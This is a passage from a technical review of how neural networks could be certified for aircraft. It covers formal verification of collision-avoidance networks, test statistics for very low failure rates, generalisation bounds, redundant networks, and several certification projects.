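| A limit on the errors made on new inputs, and a check of that limit (LM-04, LM-14) | The system makes no errors, because the sweep includes every possible input | This covers grid points only |
| Verification against requirements, for the trained network and for the version that runs in service (LM-10, IMP-11) | The original table is the requirement, and the sweep checks every entry | The table itself may be wrong, and a different computer may round differently |
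| Stability (LM-12, IMP-09) | The sweep includes every edge case in the stated range | The network's behaviour between grid points |
| Robustness in adverse conditions (LM-13, IMP-10) | The sweep includes every abnormal case in the stated range | Readings outside the range need a separate check and a safe response |
| Measured performance and complete verification (LM-09, LM-16, IMP-12) | The number of points and errors is exact | The grid is much smaller than a real system would need |

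The strongest claim is about verification against requirements, because the original table gives the right answer at every grid point. The weakest is about robustness, because bad sensor readings are a problem for the whole aircraft. This is Christensen and colleagues' own assessment, and it does not mean that EASA has accepted the claims.

They acknowledge that the guarantee applies only at the grid points. The HCAS grid has a bearing every 9 degrees, so rounding can move an intruder 9,000 feet away about 700 feet sideways. The original tables interpolated the scores for readings between grid points, while the Safety Net uses the nearest point. An earlier version, which other researchers built in 2021, proved agreement over whole boxes of the input space, using bound propagation first and then exact solvers for the remaining boxes. However, it covered only a single time to closest approach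 and one pair of aircraft speeds.

The demonstration systems are also much simpler than real ones. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, whereas the standards allow speeds of up to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full conditions would have about 1.2 billion points per network for turns and 130 million for climbs and descents. They expect a real Safety Net to be considerably larger.

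At this scale, neither HCAS nor VCAS needs a network, because a plain table of advisories would take less space than each system's Safety Net. At one byte per grid point, the table would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. More compact storage might reduce the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but the table could shrink too, because nine advisories fit into half a byte.

At full scale, networks would save memory. A plain table for turns would take about 48 GB at one byte per point. If 40 networks made errors at the same 0.35% rate as in HCAS, the corrections would take about 0.8 GB at five bytes each. That is still more than the 512 MB of memory in a current flight management computer, and the real task is harder to learn than HCAS.

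The computing time limits the sweep to a small number of inputs. HCAS took about 20 microseconds per answer on a desktop processor. At that speed, with 40 values for each input, a sweep would take:

| Inputs | Grid points | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64,000 | 1 second |
| 4 | 2.6 million | 51 seconds |
| 5 | 102 million | 34 minutes |
| 6 | 4.1 billion | 23 hours |
| 8 | 6.6 trillion | 4 years |
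| 10 | 10 quadrillion | 6,600 years |

Running many processors in parallel shortens these times, but each additional input multiplies them by 40. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 possible values per pixel.

### Images have no formal requirement

The main problem with images is that nobody can write the property to prove, and faster computers would not solve it. Engineers can translate "If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn" into limits on five inputs and a comparison of five outputs. They cannot translate "If the image shows a runway, report a runway" in this way, because nobody can list the combinations of pixel values that show a runway.

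Most of the competition's image questions are therefore about whether any small change to the pixels of a photograph with a known label can change the network's answer, a property called stability. A proof of stability rules out adversarial examples close to that photograph. It doesn't cover a photograph taken an hour later in different light, so proofs for a hundred photographs cover a hundred tiny regions of the possible inputs.

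Some researchers define the changes in physical terms. One set of questions covers every view of an object as a camera moves slightly, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Other questions concern an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, and use a second network to generate the images. The region has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Several tools settled all 60 of these questions, but the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they do not cover a wet day if it never produces images of standing water on the taxiway.

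Networks that read sensors other than cameras can have useful properties that specify only part of their correct behaviour. Collins Aerospace supplied questions about a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component, including whether the estimate stays within an expected range when the readings do. An engineer who knows the component can state this requirement without knowing the exact answer for every reading.

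Developers also have to define the network's operational design domain. EASA had given them no further guidance on this, so Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) proposed a method in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*.

### Proof without an explanation

A proof can replace structural coverage as a way of finding unintended functions if the properties determine the right output for every input. For the warning network, it would be enough to prove that the warning sounds in every state where the requirement calls for it and stays silent in every other state. Proving both properties for the whole range of readings would rule out unintended behaviour within that range. In practice, a trained network would hardly ever switch at exactly 500 feet, so the engineer would have to allow either answer in a narrow band around the threshold.

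DO-333 also expects requirements to be complete when proofs replace tests, but the ten ACAS Xu properties are far from complete. Some only rule out one of the five advisories in one kind of encounter, without specifying which of the other four the network should choose.

Even a complete set of proofs would not explain how a network works. Reluplex split the search about 1.5 million times to check the first ACAS Xu property. An engineer could follow any one of the resulting cases and see that it contains no counterexample, but would not learn what any unit is for or why the network gives the right advice. Katz and colleagues wanted automatic verification because the structure of large networks is "incomprehensible to humans".

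The lack of an explanation matters when the requirement is wrong. If the requirement calls for a warning after every take-off, as the first version of the low-altitude warning did, a verifier would prove that the network complies. Someone could still find the mistake by reading the property, but not by inspecting the weights.

After editing one line of a program, a developer can work out which other parts the change affects and check those again. But retraining a neural network can change every weight, so the verifier has to repeat all the proofs. For networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, this now takes a few hours at most. For a Safety Net, the engineer repeats the sweep and builds a new correction table, which makes the system correct at the grid points even if the new network performs badly.

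## Test statistics, generalisation and redundant networks

Nobody can write a provable requirement for recognising a runway, so developers of image networks have to rely mostly on tests. They can use statistics to turn a test result, such as two errors in 10,000 images, into an upper limit on how often the network will fail in service. This method works for modest failure rates but not for aviation's strictest ones, and every limit depends on conditions that are easy to break.

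### How long a failure-free test must last

The rule of thumb that *T* failure-free hours support a rate below 3/*T*, with 95% confidence, assumes that a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. Its probability of running for *T* hours without failing is then e^(−λT), and the rule excludes every rate that would have made such a clean result less than 5% likely:

```
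e^(-λT) = 0.05
λT = ln 20, which is about 3
T = 3/λ
```

For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, *T* is 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Software level with the same failure category | Failure-free hours | One copy | 100 copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | D | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
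| 10⁻⁵ | C | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | B | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | A | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,400 years |

Butler and Finelli of NASA made this argument about ordinary programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure over a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. One copy of such a system would run for 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but developers can rarely afford to test more than ten.

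The method still fails if programmers fix bugs during testing. Butler and Finelli used data on six programs from an earlier experiment to fit a curve of how each program's failure rate fell as programmers removed bugs. On its curve, the first program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, whose estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold while its total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

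Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, after *t* hours without a failure, an observer with no prior opinion should expect a 50:50 chance of another *t* hours without one. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a further million is about one in a thousand. An observer who already had good reason to trust the system could be more confident, but most of that confidence would come from the earlier reasons, not the test.

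Simulation can shorten testing, because the statistics depend on the number of inputs tested, not the number of hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system which receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could meet their target after 1.3 years of testing. Flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, which removes most of this advantage, but computers have become much faster since then. At ten inputs a second, 3 billion hours is about 10¹⁴ inputs. A network as fast as the small collision-avoidance networks, which take about 20 microseconds per answer, could process them all in eight months on 100 processors.

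Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but pointed out that the result is only as good as the simulator and the method of deciding which answers are right. Testing a camera network this way would require 10¹⁴ realistic images with correct labels.

### Whether this explains the limits on assurance levels

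Authorities have been more willing to consider neural networks at levels C and D than at A and B, and the amount of testing needed may be part of the reason. A company running 100 copies could complete the 300,000 hours of testing that match level C in four months, but no company could complete the 3 billion hours that match level A.

However, nobody tests conventional level A software for 3 billion hours either. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that some people cited arguments like theirs to defend DO-178B, reasoning that the standard was right not to require a demonstration of 10⁻⁹ by testing because nobody could provide one. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with that use of their work and thought developers should state openly how much confidence the evidence justifies, even when the answer is embarrassing.

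They also described how development evidence can support the possibility that a program has no faults. A fault-free program never fails, so a developer can argue for high reliability from the way people specified, reviewed and tested it, without waiting 342,000 years. This argument works for the three-condition warning program, which a reviewer can check completely, but not for a runway detector that missed ten of its 10,000 test images, because that network has known faults. Its developer has to argue from the failure rate, and test statistics can only demonstrate rates several orders of magnitude higher than level A allows.

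This explanation of the authorities' caution is an inference, and they may have other reasons. The rates and levels also match only loosely. The FAA's rates apply to failures of aircraft functions, and 300,000 hours of testing without a failure would not satisfy any level C objective on requirements or traceability. Littlewood and Strigini did suggest setting less demanding requirements for some systems, at least early in their service, and treating that as a public decision about acceptable risk, which resembles what authorities have done.

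### The conditions behind every figure

A failure-rate limit applies only if the test inputs have the same mix of conditions that the system will meet in service. Even then, an average can hide a serious fault. Suppose one approach in 100,000 is gentle with the wheels still up, and a developer tests the network that ignores the landing gear on 30,000 recorded approaches. There is a 74% chance that the recordings include no such approach. In that case, if the network is otherwise correct, it makes no errors, and the developer can claim with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one approach in 10,000.

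The claim is true, since the network fails on one approach in 100,000. But it fails on all the approaches the gear condition was written to catch. For protective systems, Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring the probability of failure on demand, which counts only the occasions when the system has to act. To show that the network misses fewer than one in a thousand, a developer would need 3,000 gentle wheels-up approaches without a missed warning. The developer would also need to have thought of that case, which is much more likely with a written requirement.

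The test inputs also have to be independent. A camera that takes ten images a second collects 36,000 in an hour, but they may all show the same airport in the same light. If low sun causes the network's errors, an hour of images on a cloudy day is closer to one test than to 36,000. Counting each image separately would make the limit look thousands of times tighter than it is.

The network's weights must also stay fixed, because failure-free hours on the old weights do not count for retrained ones. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that a bug fix in a program may introduce a worse fault than the one it removed, and that only another long run without failures can show that it did not.

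Moving an unchanged network to another computer can also alter its answers. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, treat this transfer as one of the main risks. The report comes from a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software with machine learning. Developers often train a network on one kind of computer and run it on another in flight, and may simplify it to fit. Cima and colleagues want them to show that the network still performs as measured after the move. They also consider it essential to check in flight that the incoming images resemble those the developers planned for, because the performance figures apply only to such images.

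### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is a limit on how far a model's error rate on new inputs can exceed its error rate on a known set of examples. The easiest kind uses examples that the developers kept out of training. If a network gets 100 of 10,000 such images wrong, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a margin to add to the measured 1%:

```
margin = sqrt( ln 20 / (2 × 10,000) ) = 1.2 percentage points
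```

With 95% confidence, the true error rate is therefore below 2.2%. The inequality holds for any score between 0 and 1, which makes it loose when errors are rare. An exact calculation for error counts gives a bound of about 1.2% here.

Developers can invalidate this bound by using the held-out images more than once. Suppose they train 100 networks, test them all on the same *n* images and keep one that made no errors. Some of the 100 may have passed by luck, so the 95% limit rises from 3/*n* to about 7.6/*n*. If they also adjusted later networks in response to earlier results, even the higher limit would be too low. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the test set can invalidate the guarantee unless developers carefully control how they do so.

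The classical theory tries for something more ambitious, a limit based on the training examples themselves. These are not a fair test, because training adjusted the weights to fit them. The theory deals with this by treating training as a choice from all the networks that the weights could describe, and making the margin wide enough to hold for every one of them. If there are *M* possible networks and *n* training examples, the margin is:

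```
margin = sqrt( (ln M + ln 20) / 2n )
```

A weight stored in 32 bits has 2³² possible values, so a network's *w* weights can take at most 2^(32*w*) combinations of values. The first two rows below assume 100,000 training examples for illustration, and the third uses the 1.28 million photographs on which researchers usually train that network.

| Network | Weights | Training examples | Margin, in percentage points |
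|---|---|---|---|
| Low-altitude warning | 41 | 100,000 | 6.8 |
| One ACAS Xu network | 13,000 | 100,000 | 120 |
| VGG-16, for photographs | 138 million | 1.28 million | about 3,500 |

An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the last two margins are useless. The developers would need about 1.4 billion examples to bring the ACAS Xu margin down to one percentage point. Other classical bounds measure the variety of possible networks differently, but they also grow with the number of weights.

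The margins are so wide because they have to cover the worst network that training could have produced. A large network can memorise randomly labelled photographs, getting every training example right but doing no better than guessing on new ones. A bound that depends only on the number of weights and examples must allow for that outcome, even though networks trained on real labels usually do far better. Newer bounds take this difference into account, for example by measuring how far training moved the weights or how much the finished network can be compressed. Some of these limit the error to below 100% for large networks, though the limits are typically well above the error measured in a held-out test.

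EASA commissioned a two-year, EU-funded research project on these questions, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). Airbus Protect, LNE (a French measurement laboratory) and Numalis (a French software company) carried it out. EASA wanted concrete means of compliance for learning assurance, its term for planned work to find and correct errors in a data-driven learning process. The consortium studied whether data are representative, what can guarantee generalisation, and how robust models and learning algorithms are. It selected promising methods from the literature and tried them first on toy problems, then on complex aviation uses.

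The data question comes before the other two because a bound does not cover conditions missing from the examples. Representative data contain each condition as often as it occurs in service, while complete data contain every condition that matters. These aims can conflict. A representative set of 30,000 approaches would probably include no gentle approach with the wheels up, and a set with 3,000 of them would be far from representative. A developer needs representative data to estimate the overall failure rate and complete data to test the rare cases.

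The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP final report* (2024) ends with recommendations and a generic development pipeline. The pipeline is meant to be a practical way to follow the W-shaped process that EASA and Daedalean defined earlier. That process takes the usual sequence of requirements, design and tests and adds stages for managing data, training the model and checking both. The consortium's recommendations do not become an accepted means of compliance until EASA adopts them.

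### A statistical certificate without reading the weights

Levy and Perl would certify a network if a statistical limit on its failure rate meets a target that an authority has fixed in advance, along with the range of disturbances to test. They calculate the limit with two tools, called RoMA and gRoMA:

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly, and make many randomly disturbed copies of it within the permitted range.
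2. For each copy, record the highest score that the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve, and mathematically transform them if they do not.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate the probability that a wrong answer's score crosses a set threshold.
5. Repeat this for many images, average the results and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

They illustrate it with an automatic emergency braking system that must detect pedestrians. They divide a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour among glare, lens scratches and electronic noise. They present the case as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for the network.

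That target would be very hard to reach this way. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, a number that Levy and Perl do not give. At a million images a second, the test would take 73,000 years. Counting failures would need far fewer images, because 4.6 billion independent trials without a failure support the same limit.

The bell curve in the fourth step is meant to avoid such numbers, since a fitted curve gives a probability for events too rare to appear in the sample. But a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the middle of the curve, and a thousand samples would rarely include one beyond four, so a test of fit on those samples can't establish the curve's shape that far out. Levy and Perl cite a comparison in which RoMA's estimates for ACAS Xu networks differed from exact calculations by less than 1%, and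 took under 16 minutes instead of hours. That accuracy is useful for a failure rate of one in ten, but an error of even a hundredth of a percentage point would be 100,000 times larger than 10⁻⁹.

A more basic gap in the sampling is that the method starts from correctly classified images, so it leaves out every pedestrian whom the network misses in an undisturbed image. A network could miss one pedestrian in a hundred and still get an excellent stability score on the other ninety-nine. The limit is also a probability per disturbed image, while the target is a rate per hour. At ten images a second, a 10⁻⁹ chance of error per image allows up to 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ errors per hour. The developer therefore needs a separate argument about how often glare occurs and how many wrong images in a row would stop the car from braking.

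Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling may miss a narrow region of inputs where the network fails badly, that the certificate does not cover conditions outside the agreed range, and that the guarantee fails if the scores do not fit the curve. Their most useful idea is that an authority should have to state publicly what failure rate it will tolerate. Sampling could then supply evidence for modest failure rates. Showing fewer than one failure in a thousand with 99% confidence takes 4,600 failure-free trials, and an outside laboratory could repeat them after every update without seeing the weights.

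### Two networks instead of one

A developer who cannot show that one network is reliable enough might install two. Engineers have long done this with hardware, where a spare computer with its own power supply is unlikely to fail at the same time as the first. One research system for reading airport signs does the same with two different networks.

Suppose each of two runway detectors misses 1% of runways, and the system reports a runway if either detects one. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss 1% of 1% of runways, or 0.01%. If the second detector misses a fifth of the runways that the first misses, the system misses 0.2%. The second detector still removes four fifths of the first's misses, but a safety case that assumed independence would understate the system's miss rate by a factor of twenty. Reporting a runway when only one detector finds it also adds false alarms. If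 each detector raises a false alarm in 1% of cases, the pair does so in up to 2%.

The overlap can arise even if the networks have nothing in common. Suppose 5% of images have the sun low behind the runway, each network misses a fifth of those, and neither misses any others. Each then misses 1% overall. If their misses are independent within the low-sun images, both miss the same 4% of them, which is 0.2% of all images. Littlewood and Strigini gave this explanation for programs. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too.

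Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-launch decision program from one specification, without communicating. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million inputs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that recalculates the figures, two or more versions would have failed on about 127 of those inputs if failures were independent. In the experiment, two or more versions failed on 1,255 inputs.

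Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which write programs from instructions in ordinary language. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of the million inputs, against 115 expected. The programs were written in three languages by agents and models from several companies, yet similar bugs recurred across them, often where the specification was difficult or ambiguous.

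Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and about two thirds of the groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently at the average rate for a single program, a group of three would have failed less than once in the million inputs, a reduction by a factor of several hundred rather than three.

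These experiments concern programs that people or AI agents wrote, so they do not show how much the failures of two neural networks would overlap, but there are reasons to expect considerable overlap. Adversarial images made to fool one network often fool another with a different structure, although such images are rare in ordinary use. Two networks trained on the same labels also share any mistakes in them, much as the 27 student programs shared a specification. If the recorded flights contain no gentle approach with the wheels up, two warning networks trained on them could both ignore the landing gear. The second network would then add no protection on such an approach, however different its structure. Separately collected data or a different kind of sensor would help more than a second design. For example, low sun that blinds a camera does not affect radar.

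Developers can measure the overlap directly when failures are common enough. Two detectors tested on 100,000 independent images would share about 200 misses if the true rate of shared misses is 0.2%, and about ten if their misses are independent. This method doesn't work at the low failure rates where redundancy would be most valuable. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail simultaneously at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, instead of the roughly 10⁻¹⁰ that independence would give. A 100-year test would probably show no simultaneous failure, and the developers might conclude that the versions were independent.

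## Attempts to certify neural networks for aircraft

In 2024, Luettig and colleagues reported that commercial aircraft carried no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. Developers have tried to change this in at least four documented projects. Researchers applied certification rules to two hypothetical systems, an airport sign reader and a runway alignment system. The avionics maker Collins Aerospace and the Swiss company Daedalean worked with the authorities on real products. The projects differ in how many DO-178C objectives the developers met as written, which they replaced with other evidence, and which they left open.

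### An airport sign reader at level D

Pilots taxiing at a busy airport read signs to know where they are and where they may not go. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, designed a network that finds these signs in images from a forward-facing camera. They considered three uses for it:

- An aid that reads signs aloud is level D, because the pilot can still see the signs.
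- A monitor that warns the crew at a "do not enter" sign, and brakes if they don't react, is level C.
- A source of position for an aircraft that taxis itself is level A or B.

They built the level D version. The network receives an image of 128 by 128 pixels. It must find more than 95% of the signs and report the type and position of each within 100 milliseconds. Ordinary character-recognition software then reads the text.

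The researchers used a flight simulator to generate about 1,000 pictures of signs at four American airports. They kept 500 and set aside 30% of these for testing. They also added about 50 real images from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network scored above 99% on the combined test images.

In their earlier analysis, Dmitriev and colleagues had proposed a way to fit the weights into DO-178C using DO-331, the supplement on model-based development. Under DO-331, a developer can build a working model of the software and treat it as the low-level requirements from which programmers write the code. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained network as such a model, and the written requirements and training data as the high-level requirements. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so developers don't have to trace the weights to anything or show that the tests cover them.

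This works only if the authority accepts the classification. If the authority counted the weights as parameter data instead, the developer would have to verify that the file was correct and complete, even at level D. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network, because it means verifying all the behaviour that the weights produce.

The study addresses 11 of the 26 objectives at level D. Most of the others concern planning, record-keeping and quality assurance, which are much the same for a network as for a program.

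| Objectives | How the study dealt with them |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements exist | Met with written requirements and training data |
| They comply with the system requirements and trace to them | The same written requirements serve at both levels. Reviewers compared the training images with them |
| They are accurate and consistent | Met by peer review |
| Derived requirements go to the safety assessment | Partly met. Every requirement counts as derived, because there was no aircraft project, and the researchers made no formal safety assessment |
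| The code does what the requirements ask and copes with abnormal inputs (two objectives) | Tested on a desktop computer |
| Tests cover every high-level requirement | Met by peer review of the test images, sorted by requirement |
| The developer defines the architecture, loads the code on the aircraft's computer and shows that it is compatible (three objectives) | Left out, because conventional methods would work |

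The tests are weaker evidence than the table suggests. At first, the network did worse on the synthetic test images than on the images used for tuning. The researchers examined its mistakes, found too few training images for some conditions and errors in the labelled positions of some signs, and kept improving the data and retraining until the network passed. By then the test images were no longer new to the developers, so the final score may be too favourable. A small test on new images would have been enough. For example, if the network missed signs in two of 200 new, independent images, its true failure rate would be below about 3% with 95% confidence, and the requirement allows 5%.

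### The sign reader at level C

At level C, objectives for low-level requirements and statement coverage apply, so classifying the network as low-level requirements does not help. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues therefore added a second network, as different from the first as they could make it, to the version that warns the crew and applies the brakes.

| | First network | Second network |
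|---|---|---|
| Type | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which proposes locations and then classifies them |
| Layers in its main part | 19 | 50 |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
| Developer | One team member | Another team member |

A conventional program, the safety monitor, compares the two networks' answers. It passes on the first network's answer if both report the same type of sign in roughly the same place, and otherwise marks the output as invalid. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that this arrangement allows each network to be level D while the whole system is level C. That argument might fail in Europe, since, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a lower level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system.

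The monitor measures agreement by drawing a box around the sign each network detects and dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. It accepts any value of at least 0.32, so two boxes of equal size could be offset by half their width and still pass. The researchers chose this threshold so that the system would give a valid answer more than 95% of the time, not to meet a target for wrong answers. They report an average agreement of 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.54, which is impossible for numbers between 0 and 1. This is probably a misprint, but it makes the choice of threshold hard to check.

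Level C added 23 objectives to the analysis.

| Number | Objectives | How the study dealt with them |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Include low-level requirements that exist, are accurate and comply with the high-level requirements | Met by testing the networks and by peer review |
| 4 | The compiled code complies with the low-level requirements and copes with abnormal inputs, and its test procedures and results are correct | Tests of the network models, not of the code on aircraft hardware |
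| 4 | Derived low-level requirements go to the safety assessment, low-level requirements trace to high-level ones, tests cover the low-level requirements, and tests run every statement | Replaced by the second network and the monitor |
| 1 | Tests cover the ways in which parts of the software exchange data and control each other | Left out, because conventional methods would work |

Dmitriev and colleagues say the architecture justifies five objectives, but they cite it for only four in their analysis. Some of their claims to have met objectives are also doubtful. For example, they peer-reviewed the networks to show that the design conforms to standards, but a reviewer can check a network's structure without learning what its weights do.

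The four replaced objectives are the ones that would normally expose unintended functions. The second network can stop the effect of such a function in flight, but only if it does not make the same mistake as the first, and it does not help engineers find the function during development. Redundant networks can fail together, and the study does not measure how often these two made the same mistake.

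Both sets of images also follow the same written list of conditions, which includes three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day. Night is not on the list, so the data requirements would not prompt either developer to include it. The list specifies images taken 10 to 16 metres from a sign, but the original requirement, which the researchers kept, covers signs up to 75 metres away.

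The researchers built a tool that links each image to the data requirements it meets, so a reviewer can see which conditions have few images. This restores some of the traceability that the weights lack. However, the tool cannot show that a condition is missing from the list, so it would report full coverage even if there were no images beyond 16 metres.

### Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude adviser

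Collins Aerospace chose a much simpler function for its first application to the FAA. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude for an aircraft, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

The FAA handled the project through an issue paper, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle how to show compliance when existing guidance doesn't cover something new. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins first submitted a white paper with three kinds of information:

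- the design of the network, its intended use and the conditions in which it should operate
- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the training process
- test results showing that the trained network meets its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The agreed method became an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment. Although the network was only a small part of a larger product, the FAA did not relax the assurance requirements.

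Bezzecchi and colleagues do not go through the DO-178C objectives one by one, so we cannot tell which ones Collins met as written. At level D, Collins would not have had to trace the weights or measure statement coverage. The evidence about operating conditions and training data seems to have supplemented the usual evidence.

The adviser should also be easier to test than the sign reader, whose developers had to label every image. The algorithm that the network replaces can supply a right answer for any combination of inputs, so Collins could compare the network's answers with the algorithm's on as many combinations as computing time allowed.

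The public account comes partly from Collins, the applicant. Darren Cofer, one of the three people who wrote the paper, works there, as does Kyle Ford, who described the project at a business aviation conference in 2025. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Ford as saying that the function was not a new capability and that "the goal was to test the certification path itself". Ford said that Collins had worked with the FAA for more than a year and had "proved it could be done". According to both sources, Collins deliberately chose a low-risk function.

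Neither source reports that the FAA has approved a product containing the network, and there appears to be no other public record of such an approval. An issue paper settles which evidence the FAA will accept. The company must still supply that evidence and obtain authorisation for the equipment, and installing it in an aircraft needs separate approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that the project showed machine learning can be certified under existing processes, but the published evidence shows only that Collins and the FAA have taken the important step of agreeing on a method.

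### Daedalean and Avidyne's traffic detector

Daedalean helped shape the guidance that EASA would apply to products like its own. The company's two studies with the agency contributed to proposed guidance for systems that assist people, according to AIN's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance* (2021). Daedalean then worked with Avidyne, an American avionics company, on PilotEye. Its neural network looks for hazards such as birds and helicopters in camera images and helps a single pilot in a small aircraft notice them.

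Daedalean expected PilotEye to be certified at the end of 2024 or in early 2025, according to Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave the date as early 2025. But later in 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues still expected EASA's first formal approvals of learned systems by the end of that year, so EASA had not approved PilotEye by the forecast date. It is unclear whether EASA or the FAA has approved it since.

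No public account appears to compare PilotEye with the DO-178C objectives. Its developers could argue for a low assurance level, because a pilot who keeps looking out is no worse off when the system misses an aircraft. The argument weakens if pilots come to rely on the system and look out less.

PilotEye is harder to test than the altitude adviser because no algorithm can supply the right answer for a camera image. Encounters with other aircraft are also rare in ordinary flying, so developers have to stage them. Jon Damush, who runs the avionics company uAvionix, said at the conference Evans covered that Iris Automation, another developer of camera-based traffic detection, had flown more than 17,000 encounters to train its algorithms. If a company instead kept 17,000 independent encounters for testing and its system missed none, it could claim with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer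 than about one in 5,700. That result would be useful evidence for a system that assists a pilot, but it would not justify relying on the system alone.

### A runway alignment system at level A

In July 2026, the FAA published a study of a much more demanding use. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of the runway after touchdown. The researchers, who work for GE, assumed level A because losing steering or steering wrongly could be catastrophic. The FAA funded the study but does not treat it as policy.

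The aircraft has cameras on its nose and each wing. Each camera sends images to its own network, which calculates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and the angle between its nose and that line. A filter in front of each network is meant to block images unlike those used in training. The flight management system combines the three networks' outputs and sends steering commands to the autopilot. Paul and colleagues consider versions of the system with and without a human override.

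They used an existing public network that reads images of 8 by 16 pixels and has only about 2,300 adjustable numbers. Its developers trained it on about 179,000 flight simulator images of one runway. Their results show how much the conditions in the training data matter. The figures below are average squared errors, so lower is better.

| Test images | Network trained on afternoon images only | Network trained on all four conditions |
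|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Morning | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Overcast | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Night | 68.9 | 15.7 |

Training on all four conditions greatly reduced the error at night, but that error was still four to six times as large as in the other conditions.

### The three Overarching Properties

Paul and colleagues used the Overarching Properties instead of trying to meet the DO-178C objectives for the network. The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as the basis for another way to show compliance when existing standards do not suit a product. A product must have all three properties: the written behaviour is what people want (intent), the product does what is written (correctness), and any part that the written behaviour does not need does no unacceptable harm (innocuity).

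An applicant makes a structured argument for each property, with a claim and a set of premises, and must support every premise with evidence. Paul and colleagues wrote general arguments that developers could adapt to any system with a trained, frozen network.

To satisfy intent, the requirements must be correct, complete and verifiable. The training data must suit the system's operating conditions and contain no incorrect or malicious examples. The data fall under intent because they largely take the place of low-level requirements.

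To show correctness, the developer must demonstrate that the component meets its requirements on data not used in development. The developer checks the network after training and again on the computer that will run it in flight, or on a suitable substitute. This argument is close to ordinary testing, and an applicant could support it with the statistics and proofs described earlier.

Innocuity is more difficult, because nobody can generally trace the parts of a network to requirements, as Paul and colleagues accept. They argue from consequences instead:

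1. An unacceptable impact is anything that violates the safety assessment of the whole system.
2. A failure condition is any behaviour of the network or its filter that can contribute to such an impact. This includes a wrong answer to an ordinary image, even if the network is performing as well as anyone expected.
3. Engineers identify every failure condition in a safety assessment of the component.
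4. They write a requirement to mitigate each one, either in the component or in the system that receives its answers.
5. If an unneeded part of the network could have an unacceptable impact, that behaviour would be a failure condition, and the engineers would already have mitigated it. Therefore no part can have an unacceptable impact.

### What the innocuity argument depends on

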